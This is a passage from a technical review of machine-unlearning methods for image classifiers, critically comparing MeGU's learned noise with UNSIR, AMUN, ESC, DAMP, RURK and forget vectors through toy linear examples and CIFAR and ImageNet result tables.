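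Longer training does not necessarily fix this. Suppose the row for class 2 changes from (0, 1) to (0, 10) and the other rows stay the same. The noisy image now gets class 2 with a probability of 0.995, and the loss is nearly zero. The clean image still gets class 1 with a probability of 0.87, as before, so the classifier has learned to respond to the noise without forgetting anything. Gradient descent would not reach exactly these weights, because its first step already lowers the probability of class 1 on the clean image. If the relabelled image carried no noise, no weights could fit its new label and still give the clean image class 1.

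The negative noise also works differently here than in UNSIR. In UNSIR it is given the label of the forget class and causes a large change in the weights, whereas in MeGU it is given the perturbing label and makes the change smaller. Wang and colleagues say that the negative noise disrupts the forgotten class and the positive noise smooths the training, but in the toy example both make the update smaller.

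There is a case for softening. He et al. argue that plain relabelling teaches the network false statements, such as that a bird is a butterfly, and that these conflict with what it learns from the retained images. NatMU therefore blends each forget image with a retained photograph and gives the blend the retained photograph's label. Training then strengthens the correct link between butterfly content and the label "butterfly", and the network learns to ignore the bird because it interferes with predicting that label.

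MeGU's positive noise has a similar role to the butterfly in NatMU's blended image. However, NatMU also fades parts of the forget image, while MeGU leaves it intact. More importantly, blending in a butterfly helps the network on other butterfly photographs, whereas positive noise may not help in this way, as the min-max results showed.

### Results against the retrained model

MeGU does well when the forget set is a whole class. Wang and colleagues report 13 such runs on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-20, which has the same photographs grouped into 20 broader classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% every time, as it does after retraining. Accuracy on the other classes ranged from 0.4 points below the retrained model's to 1.8 points above it.

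Reaching 0% is not difficult in this setting, though, since Amnesiac, an older method that relabels the forget images at random and adds no noise, also did so in all 13 runs. MeGU had higher retained accuracy in 12 of them. For "rocket" in ResNet18, retained accuracy was 75.75% with MeGU and 73.59% with Amnesiac.

Unlearning only part of a class is harder. In CIFAR-20, beetles belong to the broader class "insects". A model retrained without beetle photographs still labels about 68% of beetles correctly as insects, because its training data includes bees and cockroaches. Good unlearning should therefore leave beetle accuracy near 68%, not near zero. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten images in per cent.

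| Network and forget set | Original | Retrained | MeGU | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, beetle | 82.64 | 67.71 | 70.40 | 40.97 |
| ResNet18, snail | 69.88 | 37.59 | 50.27 | 9.90 |
| ResNet18, whale | 77.08 | 67.27 | 72.55 | 20.92 |
| ResNet18, fox | 72.40 | 6.08 | 13.12 | 4.34 |
| ResNet18, skyscraper | 90.36 | 67.53 | 69.14 | 5.12 |
| Vision transformer, sea | 98.44 | 74.22 | 12.76 | 17.97 |
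| ResNet18, 100 random images | 94.03 | 94.40 | 85.59 | 55.35 |
| Vision transformer, 100 random images | 99.71 | 99.41 | 96.27 | 74.88 |

MeGU comes within about five points of the retrained model on beetle, whale and skyscraper, far closer than Amnesiac. Wang and colleagues also count snail as a close match, but MeGU differs from the retrained model by almost 13 points there. On fox, Amnesiac is closer to the retrained model than MeGU is.

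The largest gap between the MeGU network and the retrained model is for "sea" on the vision transformer. The retrained model still recognises 74.22% of these images as natural scenes, while the MeGU network recognises 12.76%, even fewer than after random relabelling. The MeGU network's membership-inference score is also far below the retrained model's, at 0.20% compared with 41.43%. Wang and colleagues single this case out as a success because of that score, which they compare with 69.20% for UNSIR.

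*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* argues that a network should treat forgotten data like data it has never seen, which would make such a low score an error. Wang and colleagues partly agree. They argue for matching the retrained model's accuracy because of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something draws attention to it. They don't apply this reasoning to membership inference, although images with unusually low scores could also attract attention.

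The problem with "sea" probably comes from relabelling itself. A perturbing label is meant to differ from the true one, so MeGU trains the network to call every sea photograph something other than a natural scene, while the retrained model usually does call it a natural scene. He and colleagues call this over-forgetting. As fine-tuning continues, accuracy on the forget set falls to the retrained model's level and then below it, so a good score can depend on stopping at the right moment. In their own experiments with NatMU, they report that the difference from the retrained model shrank from 39.44 to 1.72 points for one CIFAR-20 forget set. Wang and colleagues write that more epochs would improve MeGU further, but for "sea" on the transformer, more epochs would presumably widen the gap from the retrained model.

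On ResNet18, the opposite needs explaining, because the MeGU network retains more than the retrained model in all five sub-class runs in the table. After training to mislabel beetle photographs, it still labels 70% of beetles correctly, compared with 41% for Amnesiac's network. The toy suggests a possible reason, which is that the training images carried noise and the evaluation images do not. But the two methods also choose labels differently, and perhaps use different training settings, so this comparison can't establish whether the noise is responsible.

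For random images the forgetting itself is hard to justify, because the original network is already closer to the retrained model than MeGU is on a common unlearning score. *AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) describes this score, which averages the absolute differences from the retrained model over several measures. Over the three measures that Wang and colleagues report (retained accuracy, forget accuracy and membership score), the average difference on ResNet18 is 16.6 points for MeGU and 1.8 for the original network with no unlearning. On the transformer the figures are 21.9 and 1.1. Most of the gap between the two comes from the membership scores, but the original network is also closer on forget accuracy in both cases.

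The retrained ResNet18 is also an imperfect reference. Its retained accuracy is 92.42%, against 95.31% for the original. Removing 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images should not lower accuracy by nearly three points, so some of the drop is probably variation between training runs.

*AMUN* uses a milder method for random forget images. For each one, it searches for the closest altered version that the network already misclassifies, and it labels that version with the network's wrong answer. The clean forget image stays in the training data with its true label. This makes the network less confident around the image without training it to misclassify the image itself. After a ResNet-18 had unlearned 10% of CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 94.49% for the retrained model, and a strong membership test did no better than guessing. MeGU's random forget set was much smaller,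 so the methods can't be ranked directly from these numbers.

### Which part does the work?

Wang and colleagues tested two variants of MeGU, each with a part removed, in four of the whole-class runs on CIFAR-100. One keeps the noise but draws the labels at random, and the other keeps the perturbing labels but adds no noise. The first three numeric columns give accuracy on the forgotten class, and the last two on the retained classes.

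| Network and class | Forgotten: random labels, noise | Forgotten: perturbing labels, no noise | Forgotten: full MeGU | Retained: no noise | Retained: full MeGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, rocket | 56.51 | 3.32 | 0 | 75.46 | 75.75 |
| ResNet18, mushroom | 57.12 | 4.55 | 0 | 76.07 | 76.25 |
| Vision transformer, rocket | 56.51 | 3.84 | 0 | 91.96 | 92.34 |
| Vision transformer, mushroom | 72.66 | 10.17 | 0 | 91.79 | 92.33 |

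Most of the forgetting happens without any noise. The perturbing labels alone reduce accuracy on the forgotten class from 82–98% to 3–10%. They also bring the membership-inference score to 0.00% in all four runs, so the noise isn't needed for that result. The noise adds the last few points of forgetting and 0.2 to 0.5 points of retained accuracy. If Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-100's 100 test images per class, as seems likely from the figures, the gain in forgetting amounts to three to ten images. The table has no error bars, but forgetting improves in all four runs.

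This is the opposite of what the toy predicts. In the toy, noise during training protects the old answer on clean images, but here the clean images lose it more completely. Memorisation may explain the difference. A deep network can learn the wrong label for each training photograph separately, which leaves other rockets with some of their old label. Varying the noise makes individual photographs harder to memorise, so the new labels might then spread to the whole class. If this is right, plain random noise would help too.

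The results support adding something to the images, but they don't show that it has to be learned or that it has to be a pair of noises. The ablation has no variant with random noise of the same size, the positive noise alone, or the negative noise alone. Wang and colleagues say that the ablation explores the distinct roles of the two noises, but every variant contains either both or neither.

*AMUN* contains the kind of controls that are missing here. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 for 20 epochs on altered images that carried the wrong label the network already gave them. They then replaced these images in turn with

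- clean forget images carrying the same wrong labels,
- clean forget images carrying a different wrong label,
- the altered images carrying a different wrong label,
- forget images with random noise of the same length, carrying the original wrong labels.

Test accuracy held up best when Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used the altered images with the network's own wrong labels. Every substitute lowered accuracy more, especially when the training data included no retained images. Their explanation is that the altered images with those labels do not contradict what the network has learned. MeGU's small gain in retained accuracy fits this explanation, since its positive noise is meant to bring an image closer to its new label. But Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues searched for an alteration to each specific image and stopped only when the network's answer changed. MeGU trains its noise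 without an underlying image, and in the toy example the answer does not change, since class 1 still has a probability of 0.72 on the noisy image. The controls measured only test accuracy, so they do not show whether random noise would make the network forget a class as effectively as learned noise does.

The variant with random labels leaves accuracy on the forgotten class at 56% to 73%, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the guided labels are essential. The result is puzzling because Amnesiac, which also uses random labels but no noise, reached 0% on the same two classes in the same two networks, so random labels by themselves don't prevent forgetting.

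Amnesiac may simply have trained harder, which would fit its lower retained accuracy. Alternatively, random labels and noise may interfere with each other. If the positive noise matches the random label, the noise is the only part of the input that predicts the label, because the photograph contains no information about it. The network can then learn most easily by following the noise, as the toy classifier does when its second row grows to (0, 10), and clean photographs keep their old class. Perturbing labels do depend on the photograph, so the network can learn them from image content, and what it learns carries over to clean images. Rerunning the random-label variant without noise, under identical settings, would separate the two explanations. The figures call for some caution because the value for "rocket" is 56.51% in both networks, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

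### The noise weight

To choose α and the rank constant τ, Wang and colleagues tried different values of both on CIFAR-100, averaging three runs per setting. They lowered the learning rate to 0.00001, a thirtieth of the usual rate for ResNet18, so that the network would forget only partially, making differences between settings visible.

Their description of the results is hard to follow. They write that a higher α generally goes with lower accuracy on the retain set, and they explain this by the positive noise aligning the altered images better with the retained data. But better alignment should raise retained accuracy. They then write that α and τ show hardly any clear pattern because retained accuracy is saturated. They recommend an α of 0.7 to 0.9 and a τ of 0.2 to 0.3.

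"Retain" may be a mistake for "forget". The discussion of the ablation contains a similar mistake, since it reports a fall of more than 50 points in "retain accuracy" for "rocket", which can only refer to the forget set. If the word should be "forget", a higher α would mean more complete forgetting. That would explain the recommendation and agree with the toy example, where the clean image loses more of its old class as α rises from 0 to 0.7 to 1. If the sentence is correct as printed, a higher α harms the retained classes, and the recommended range is odd.

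In either case, the study provides little evidence about the value of combining the two noises. A mixture with α = 0.9 is mostly positive noise if the two noises have similar lengths. If it performs as well as one with α = 0.7, the negative noise may be unnecessary.

### Shared and unique features

According to Wang and colleagues, the negative noise suppresses all features of the forgotten class, including those it shares with the class of the perturbing label. The positive noise then restores the shared features, so only those unique to the forgotten class remain suppressed. The weight α controls the balance between the two noises.

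For a linear classifier, the algebra partly bears them out. Starting from zero, one step of each kind gives N_pos = w_p − w̄ and N_neg = w̄ − w_t. Here w_p and w_t are the weight rows of the perturbing and the true class, and w̄ is the average row. If w̄ is zero, the mixture is

N = αw_p − (1 − α)w_t

If both rows contain a common part s, it appears in the mixture with weight α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. The common part therefore cancels at α = 0.5. At α = 0.7, it has weight 0.4, and the part unique to the true class has weight −0.3. The noise as an input pattern therefore does what Wang and colleagues describe if α is above 0.5 and the two noises are about equal in length.

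The difficulty is in the next step, from the input to the weights. We add a third coordinate to the toy example that classes 1 and 2 share, so the rows become (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −2), and the mixture becomes (−0.3, 0.7, 0.4). We then take an image (1, 0, 1) of class 1 and relabel it as class 2. The table shows how much the weights of class 1 fall in one training step, per unit of learning rate.

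| Training input | Weight on the unique feature | Weight on the shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Image plus mixture | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Without noise, the weights on the shared and unique features fall equally. With the mixture, the weight on the shared feature falls almost as much as before, but the weight on the unique feature falls only half as much. A training step changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so suppressing a feature in the input protects the weights attached to it. For the forgotten class, this is the reverse of the intended effect, because the method should remove the connection to the unique feature.

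The mixture does benefit the perturbing class. In the same step, class 2 wrongly gains weight on the unique feature of class 1, and the mixture reduces that gain from 0.73 to 0.35. He and colleagues want to avoid this kind of false association, and avoiding it might explain the slightly higher retained accuracy in the ablation, but it would not explain the more complete forgetting. A deep network could behave differently because the layers that process the noise also change.

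Wang and colleagues erase the class "dinosaur", one of the two classes in their example of the dinosaur and the wolf. Afterwards the network scores 76.55% on the retained classes, 0.16 points more than with SSD, a method that edits selected weights. They attribute this result to the separation of shared from unique features. But the figure is an average over 99 classes, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on "wolf" would lower it by only about 0.2 points. Evidence for their explanation would have to come from accuracy on individual classes.

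## Whether the forgotten class is gone inside the network

Wang and colleagues claim that their noise suppresses features of the forgotten class, but they evaluate it by accuracy and membership inference, which depend only on the network's outputs. These measures can't distinguish a network that no longer computes the class's features from one whose last layer no longer uses them. Suppose an image of class 1 has logits (5, 2, 1). Subtracting 4 from the first logit changes the prediction to class 2 without changing any features.

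*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) includes logit masking as an extreme baseline. This method sets the forgotten class's logit to minus infinity at inference and changes no weights. In five CIFAR-10 runs with ResNet-18, each with one class to forget, the masked network's average accuracy was 0% on the forgotten class and 86.82% on the others, compared with 0% and 85.96% for the retrained model. A network that has forgotten nothing can therefore match the retrained model on both accuracy scores.

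*The Unseen Threat* contains a less artificial case. One of its baselines, EU-k, retrains the last blocks of a ResNet-18 from scratch on retained data and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. When the task was to forget a CIFAR-10 class, EU-k came the closest of nine methods to the retrained model on an average of four output scores.

### The bias of the last layer

The last layer adds a constant, called the bias, to each class's logit. Hatami and colleagues found that several unlearning methods push the forgotten class's bias far below zero, and they treat this as a sign that the last layer is hiding the class. This sign is ambiguous, because training without the forgotten class also lowers its bias. Training raises a class's bias on examples with that label and lowers it on all others, so without those examples the bias falls at every step. This happens in the retrained model too, where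 Hatami and colleagues also describe a strong shift.

In UNSIR's impair phase, the noise carries the label f and pushes the bias up, while the retained photographs push it down. In MeGU, no training example should carry the label f, so every example pushes the bias down. Some of MeGU's forgetting could come from this alone, though its low learning rates may keep the effect small.

### Training a new last layer

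*ESC* tests for hidden knowledge with a linear probe. It freezes the unlearned network up to its last layer and trains a new last layer on the frozen features. If the new layer can recognise the forgotten class, the features still separate that class from the others. *ESC* calls the probe's accuracy the knowledge retention score.

The experiments removed a tenth of the classes (one in CIFAR-10, ten in CIFAR-100). They tested nine existing unlearning methods, none of which trains reusable noise arrays as UNSIR and MeGU do. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the forgotten training images for some of the methods, first with the network's own last layer and then with the new one. The network is an AllCNN for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100.

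| Network | CIFAR-10, own layer | CIFAR-10, new layer | CIFAR-100, own layer | CIFAR-100, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.42 | 98.40 | 96.66 | 83.06 |
| Retrained | 0 | 41.28 | 0 | 54.66 |
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 6.89 | 82.99 | 0 | 40.68 |
| Pruning (ℓ1-sparse) | 0 | 62.03 | 0 | 60.56 |
| SalUn | 0 | 86.83 | 0.76 | 86.68 |
| Gradient ascent on forget images | 2.46 | 93.21 | 13.24 | 52.39 |
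| Random labels | 13.25 | 98.05 | 27.45 | 46.48 |
| Layer attack unlearning | 0.15 | 97.86 | 0 | 81.81 |
| ESC | 9.46 | 8.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

On CIFAR-10, the retrained model has never seen the forgotten class, yet a new last layer trained on its features recognises 41.28% of that class's images. Features learned from the other nine classes are evidently of some use for the tenth. The fair measure of leftover knowledge is therefore how much of the gap between 41.28% and the original network's 98.40% remains after unlearning. Random labelling leaves 99% of it, SalUn 80% and pruning 36%.

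The CIFAR-100 results are less clear. Fine-tuning, gradient ascent and random labels all score below the retrained model, but the new last layer also does worse on the retained classes, at 78%, 71% and 71%, compared with 82% for the retrained model. Some of the low scores therefore probably reflect general damage rather than forgetting. The retrained ResNet-18 also started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so its 54.66% partly reflects what it learned there.

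*ESC* attributes the leftover knowledge to the loss function. The loss depends on the logits, which are easiest to change by changing the last layer. In the AllCNN, the last layer accounted for most of the weight change under every method measured.

### What a linear probe can establish

A successful probe shows that some linear boundary in the frozen features separates the forgotten class, but not that the network uses this boundary or learned the features from the forgotten images. Part of the recovered accuracy also comes from the labelled images of the forgotten class that the tester supplies to train the probe.

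*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) found that forgotten classes stay linearly separable after unlearning, but also that a probe gets substantial accuracy on them in a model trained only on the retain set. Without that model's score for comparison, a probe accuracy of 60% could mean that unlearning failed or that it came close to ideal. The comparison probably has to be made class by class, because cars should be easier to separate than frogs in a network trained on trucks. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports probe accuracy for each forgotten class, and it differs between classes.

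A failed probe is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the information might survive in a form that no linear boundary can pick out, or in an earlier layer. *ESC*, for example, finds the main directions of the forgotten images' features and projects them out just before the last layer. The probe then scores 8.53% on CIFAR-10, but the earlier layers are unchanged, and anyone who has the weights can skip the projection. The score is also far below the retrained model's 41.28%, so this network doesn't behave as if it had never seen the class. That is consistent with *ESC*'s aim of making the class unusable, which is a stricter goal than matching the retrained model.

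Other tests rely less on training with labelled images of the forgotten class. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds one that retrains the last layer on retained images only. Because this data contains no forget labels, the expected accuracy on the forgotten class is 0%, so any recovery would be stronger evidence than a good probe score that the class remains in the network. The paper also tries to recover the class from a few examples, by averaging their features and assigning new images to the nearest average. *DECAF* (2026) measures how tightly the features of the forgotten images cluster, without training a classifier. It found tight clusters even where the network misclassified the images. Here too, a retrained model might cluster images of a class it has never seen. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which probed a ResNet-18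 on CIFAR-10, treats the linear probe as a useful but incomplete test of whether a network matches the retrained one.

### Removing the class at every depth

To separate real removal from general damage, Hatami and colleagues use two probes at each layer. One distinguishes forgotten from retained images, and the other tells the retained classes apart. Their score is

selectivity = (fall in the first probe's AUC) − (fall in the second probe's accuracy)

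with both falls measured from the original network. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random forgotten image above a random retained one. If AUC falls by 28 points and the second probe's accuracy by 10, selectivity is 18 points.

Hatami and colleagues applied this to seven existing methods on a small convolutional network that had to forget "cat" and "dog". The methods included gradient ascent, random relabelling and logit masking, but none used learned noise. They describe the selectivity of existing methods as weak, near zero or negative, and present the scores only as plots.

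Their own method, DAMP, edits the weights directly. At each layer it computes the average input for every class. It splits the forgotten class's average into a part that the retained averages can reproduce and a remainder. Scaled to length 1, the remainder is a direction q, and the layer's weights W become

W′ = W(I − α q qᵀ)

For example, if the retained averages are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the forgotten average is (2, 1, 3), the remainder is (0, 0, 3) and q is (0, 0, 1). The edit shrinks the weights on the third coordinate and leaves the others unchanged, so the layer's output for the retained averages stays the same. The strength α is larger in deep layers and where a probe separates the forgotten class well. At the third of five stages, with a probe accuracy of 90%, α is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

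Wang and colleagues also want to separate shared from unique features, but DAMP does this explicitly in the activations instead of through noise in the input.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, DAMP reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 86.20% on the others, almost the same as the retrained model. According to Hatami and colleagues, the distances between classes in its deep features were also closer to the retrained model's than those of earlier methods. But the tests favour DAMP somewhat, because it removes linear directions, which are what linear probes detect. DAMP can also greatly reduce accuracy on the retained classes. When the small convolutional network had to forget 5% of the classes in Tiny ImageNet, retained accuracy was 34.68%, against 54.69% for the retrained model.

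For the vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet, Hatami and colleagues raised every α by 3, which undermines the idea of removal. The edit multiplies the weights' response along q by 1 − α, so taken literally, this increase reverses the response and makes it at least twice as strong. The network's answers may change, but a probe could still find the class because it can use a direction regardless of its sign.

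### Recognising slightly altered images

*The Unseen Threat* leaves the network intact and changes the image instead. For a forget image x with label y, it adds small random noise many times to get altered copies x′, then computes

r(x) = P(unlearned network answers y on x′) / P(retrained model answers y on x′)

A ratio above 1 means the unlearned network recognises the altered copies more often than the retrained model does. *The Unseen Threat* calls this residual knowledge. The main experiments removed half the images of one class and covered eleven existing methods. Two of these add random noise to the weights or their updates, but none uses learned noise arrays.

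After unlearning with NTK, a method that computes the weight change in a single step, 48% of the forget images had a ratio above 1 at a noise level of 0.031, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That experiment used a small five-class subset of CIFAR-10. On the full CIFAR-10, the share was 6.95% for NGD, which fine-tunes on retained images with noisy weight updates.

These shares are hard to interpret as leftover knowledge. At the same noise level, the NGD network recognised only about 9% of the altered forget images, while the retrained model recognised about 73%, so on average the NGD network had lost far more than it should have. Two models retrained from different random starts would also disagree on borderline images, and some of those images would have ratios above 1. *The Unseen Threat* compares the retrained model only with itself, which gives exactly 1, so the normal level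 of disagreement is unknown. The 48% figure could also be too low, because its "retrained" model was first pretrained on all of CIFAR-10, presumably including the forget images.

The measure also works poorly for whole-class forgetting. A model retrained without a class almost never predicts that label, so the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can be very large or undefined. Most of MeGU's best results are for whole classes, so the measure would be of little use for checking them.

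*The Unseen Threat* proposes a remedy, RURK, that is more closely related to MeGU. RURK adds noise to the forget images and trains the network to have a high loss for their true labels, while training normally on retained images. The standard version uses random noise. Another version picks a wrong label for each image, optimises that image's noise to make the label less likely, and then trains the network to give that label anyway. MeGU's positive noise instead makes the new label more likely before training.

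On the five-class subset, the average difference from the retrained model was 2.60 points with random noise. With optimised noise it was 1.64 points after one large step, 1.88 after five small steps and 3.73 after ten. The membership scores in these averages varied by more than 11 points between trials in most of these settings, so the differences don't establish a ranking. Optimising the noise therefore brought no clear gain over random noise, a comparison missing from MeGU's ablation.

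RURK also shows that the tests can give very different results. After the network was made to forget a whole CIFAR-10 class, its accuracy on that class fell to about 4%, but it relearned the class in one epoch, while the retrained model needed almost 13.

### The missing test for learned noise

No published study appears to probe the internal features of a network unlearned with MeGU's positive and negative noise. The studies above also leave out UNSIR and min-max noise. The closest evidence for UNSIR is encouraging, since a network unlearned with it took slightly longer than the retrained model to relearn a class. But relearning changes all the weights, so its speed also depends on how easily the network trains, and a probe might give a different result.

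There are reasons to expect a probe to find the forgotten class. Random labelling, the baseline most similar to MeGU's relabelling, left almost all the information about the class in place on CIFAR-10, although *ESC* ran it without retained data, which MeGU uses. MeGU's short, gentle fine-tuning also gives the features little chance to change. In UNSIR's CIFAR-100 run, the much lower learning rate in the earlier layers may have confined most of the forgetting to the last layer.

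The test would take little compute. It would involve training a new last layer on the frozen features of each of four models (the original network, the retrained model, full MeGU and MeGU without noise) and comparing their accuracy on the forgotten class. If full MeGU scored closer to the retrained model than MeGU without noise did, that would be the first direct evidence that the noise changes what the network represents.

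## Forget vectors and visual prompts: steering without any change of weights

UNSIR and MeGU use noise to train the network, and the finished network runs without it. A provider can instead leave the weights unchanged and add a learned pattern to every input while the network is in use. Researchers first tried this to make fixed networks more useful, and later to make them forget.

### Patterns that help a fixed network

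Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, used a single learned pattern to make image classifiers perform a new task. They placed a small picture of a handwritten digit in the middle of a learned frame, which was the same for every picture, and let ten arbitrary ImageNet classes stand for the ten digits. The network Inception V3 then classified 97.5% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10 photographs it reached 69.1%. The method relies mostly on what the network has already learned. With random weights, Inception V3 reached only 45.4% on the digits, and four of the five other networks stayed below 19%, but the fifth reached 93.3%.

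Elsayed and colleagues point out that a linear classifier can't take on a new task this way. Its logits for an image x with an added pattern δ are Wx + Wδ, and the second term is the same for every image. The pattern can favour some classes over others, but it can't change how the classifier processes the image. Reprogramming therefore depends on the nonlinear layers, where the pattern and the image interact.

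Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, call such a pattern a visual prompt. They trained a frame 30 pixels wide for CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions. Across 12 datasets, the frame raised average accuracy from 54.2% to 78.2%. Training a new last layer gave 83.1%, and fine-tuning all the weights gave 86.9%. The frame helped most on datasets where CLIP had done badly. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 88.4% on house numbers, but fell by about a point on food and pets. For ordinary image classifiers, which don't compare images with text, prompts scored over 40 points lower than a new last layer.

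In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) optimised the design of objects themselves so that vision systems would recognise them with high confidence, which amounts to positive noise for the object's true class. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes one of their experiments, in which patches on landing pads made drone landings more reliable.

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) puts an anti-adversary layer in front of a trained classifier. The layer computes a new positive noise for each image. It treats the network's current prediction as the label and takes two signed descent steps of 0.15 on the loss for that label, the opposite of what an attacker does. NES, an attack that uses only the network's outputs, cut a ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.7% to 4.8% with 10,000 queries. With the layer,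 accuracy under this attack was 72.7%, and accuracy on clean images was unchanged.

The layer reinforces the network's answer whether it is right or wrong, so it should leave the boundaries between classes unchanged. It probably protects the network by making the attacker's search harder. This fits another result from Alfarra and colleagues, that only the original network's robustness is assured against an attack designed for the layer.

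### The loss behind a forget vector

In *Forget Vectors at Play*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) added one pattern to every image to remove an ability from a classifier without changing its weights. The pattern, called a forget vector (δ), is meant to make the classifier misclassify the forget set and still classify everything else correctly. A 2026 revision of the paper adds a vision transformer and image generators.

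The vector minimises a sum of three terms:

ℓ_forget(δ) + λ₁ ℓ_retain(δ) + λ₂‖δ‖²

The retain term is the ordinary cross-entropy on retained images with the vector added. The last term penalises the vector's size. The forget term is the average over the forget set of

max{ z_y(x + δ) − max_{k≠y} z_k(x + δ), −τ }

where z_y is the logit of the true class. The difference inside the braces is the true class's lead over its closest rival. Descent lowers that lead until the rival is ahead by τ, and then the term stays constant and its gradient is zero. The ascent in UNSIR and MeGU has no such stopping point.

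Sun and colleagues set τ and λ₂ to 1. To forget a class, they set λ₁ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and to 5 or 7 on ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To forget a random set of images, they lowered λ₁ to 1. The optimiser ran for at most 40 steps with batches of 256 images, and the learning rate shrank by a tenth at each step. On CIFAR-10 the forget vector has 3,072 numbers, while the ResNet-18 it steers has 11.17 million weights.

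In the three-class classifier from the earlier sections, the image (3, 0) has logits 3, 0 and −3, so class 1 leads class 2 by 3. Descent on the forget term alone moves the vector along (−1, 1) and stops at (−2, 2), where class 2 leads class 1 by 1. On every input, this vector lowers the class 1 logit by 2, raises the class 2 logit by 2 and leaves the class 3 logit unchanged.

| Input | True class | Logits without the vector | Logits with the vector | Answer with the vector |
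|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 3, 0, −3 | 1, 2, −3 | 2 |
| (0, 3) | 2 | 0, 3, −3 | −2, 5, −3 | 2 |
| (−2, −2) | 3 | −2, −2, 4 | −4, 0, 4 | 3 |
| (5, 0) | 1 | 5, 0, −5 | 3, 2, −5 | 1 |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 3 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | −2.5, 1.5, 1 | 2 |

The image (5, 0) is so typical of class 1 that the classifier still recognises it. The image (−0.5, −0.5) should keep its class, but it lies close to the boundary and the vector pushes it across. A longer vector would make the classifier get (5, 0) wrong too, but would also cause more errors like the one in the last row. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two effects.

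In a linear classifier, a forget vector has the same effect as changing the biases, but it can do more in a deep network, as reprogramming shows. Sun and colleagues don't compare their vector with simply changing the biases, so it is unclear how much of its effect depends on interaction with the image.

### Forgetting a whole class

Sun and colleagues compared the forget vector with nine methods that change the weights. They ranked the methods by their average distance from the retrained model over four measures: unlearning accuracy (the share of forget images that the network gets wrong), a membership score (the share of forget images that a test classes as never used in training), accuracy on the retained training images, and test accuracy. The table shows the forget vector next to the weight-changing method that came closest to the retrained model in each setting. Figures are in per cent,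 except in the last column, which is in points.

| Network and data | Method | Forget images wrong | Retained accuracy | Test accuracy | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Retrained | 100 | 99.91 | 94.92 | 0 |
| | Forget vector | 97.88 | 97.25 | 90.90 | 2.30 |
| | UAM | 97.57 | 99.08 | 93.20 | 1.61 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet-10 | Retrained | 100 | 99.66 | 97.11 | 0 |
| | Forget vector | 87.23 | 94.77 | 94.04 | 7.33 |
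| | SCRUB | 99.12 | 99.75 | 97.24 | 0.77 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-10 | Retrained | 100 | 99.97 | 99.85 | 0 |
| | Forget vector | 95.92 | 99.13 | 99.26 | 1.53 |
| | SCRUB | 99.10 | 98.90 | 99.33 | 1.71 |

On CIFAR-10, the vector ranks third of the ten methods. It forgets slightly more than UAM, but its test accuracy is four percentage points below the retrained model's. The test figures evidently leave out the forgotten class, since the retrained model could not otherwise score above 90%. On the other nine classes, the error rate is 9.1% with the vector and 5.1% for the retrained model, so the vector results in nearly 80% more mistakes.

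The forget vector is much weaker with VGG-16, where it ranks fifth and the share of forget images the network misclassifies varies widely between classes, with a standard deviation of 6.55 points over ten trials. It ranks first with the vision transformer, but its small lead over SCRUB depends on the membership score, since SCRUB makes the network forget more of the class and has slightly higher test accuracy.

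The forgetting carries over to new images. When Sun and colleagues added the CIFAR-10 vectors to test images of the forgotten class, the network got 98.26% of them wrong, about the same share as for the training images. So the vector works against the class in general, not just the photographs used to make it.

### Adding vectors together

If every class has its own vector δ_k, a provider might combine stored vectors instead of optimising a new one for each request:

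δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_Kδ_K

Only the weights w need optimising, so ten classes require only ten numbers. Sun and colleagues use the same loss as before, but penalise the size of w instead of the size of δ. MeGU also mixes two learned noises, but it fixes their weights in advance with α.

Adding forget vectors together may not make a network forget several classes. In the three-class example, the vector for class 1 is (−2, 2), because class 2 is the closest rival. For the image (0, 3) of class 2, the closest rival is class 1, so the vector is (2, −2). Their sum is (0, 0), which changes nothing. Other weights don't help, because every weighted sum lies on the same line and moves inputs towards class 1 or class 2. The vector (−7/3, −7/3) would make the classifier answer class 3 for both images, but no weighted sum of the two class vectors equals it.

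Sun and colleagues tried various weights for two class vectors with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The first two numeric columns after the weights give the percentage of images the network got wrong, and the last gives its accuracy on the other eight classes.

| Weight w₁ | Weight w₂ | Class 1 wrong | Class 2 wrong | Other classes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 91 | 12 | 91 |
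| 1 | 0 | 100 | 39 | 69 |
| 0 | 1 | 13 | 100 | 65 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 82 | 88 | 88 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 98 | 99 | 76 |
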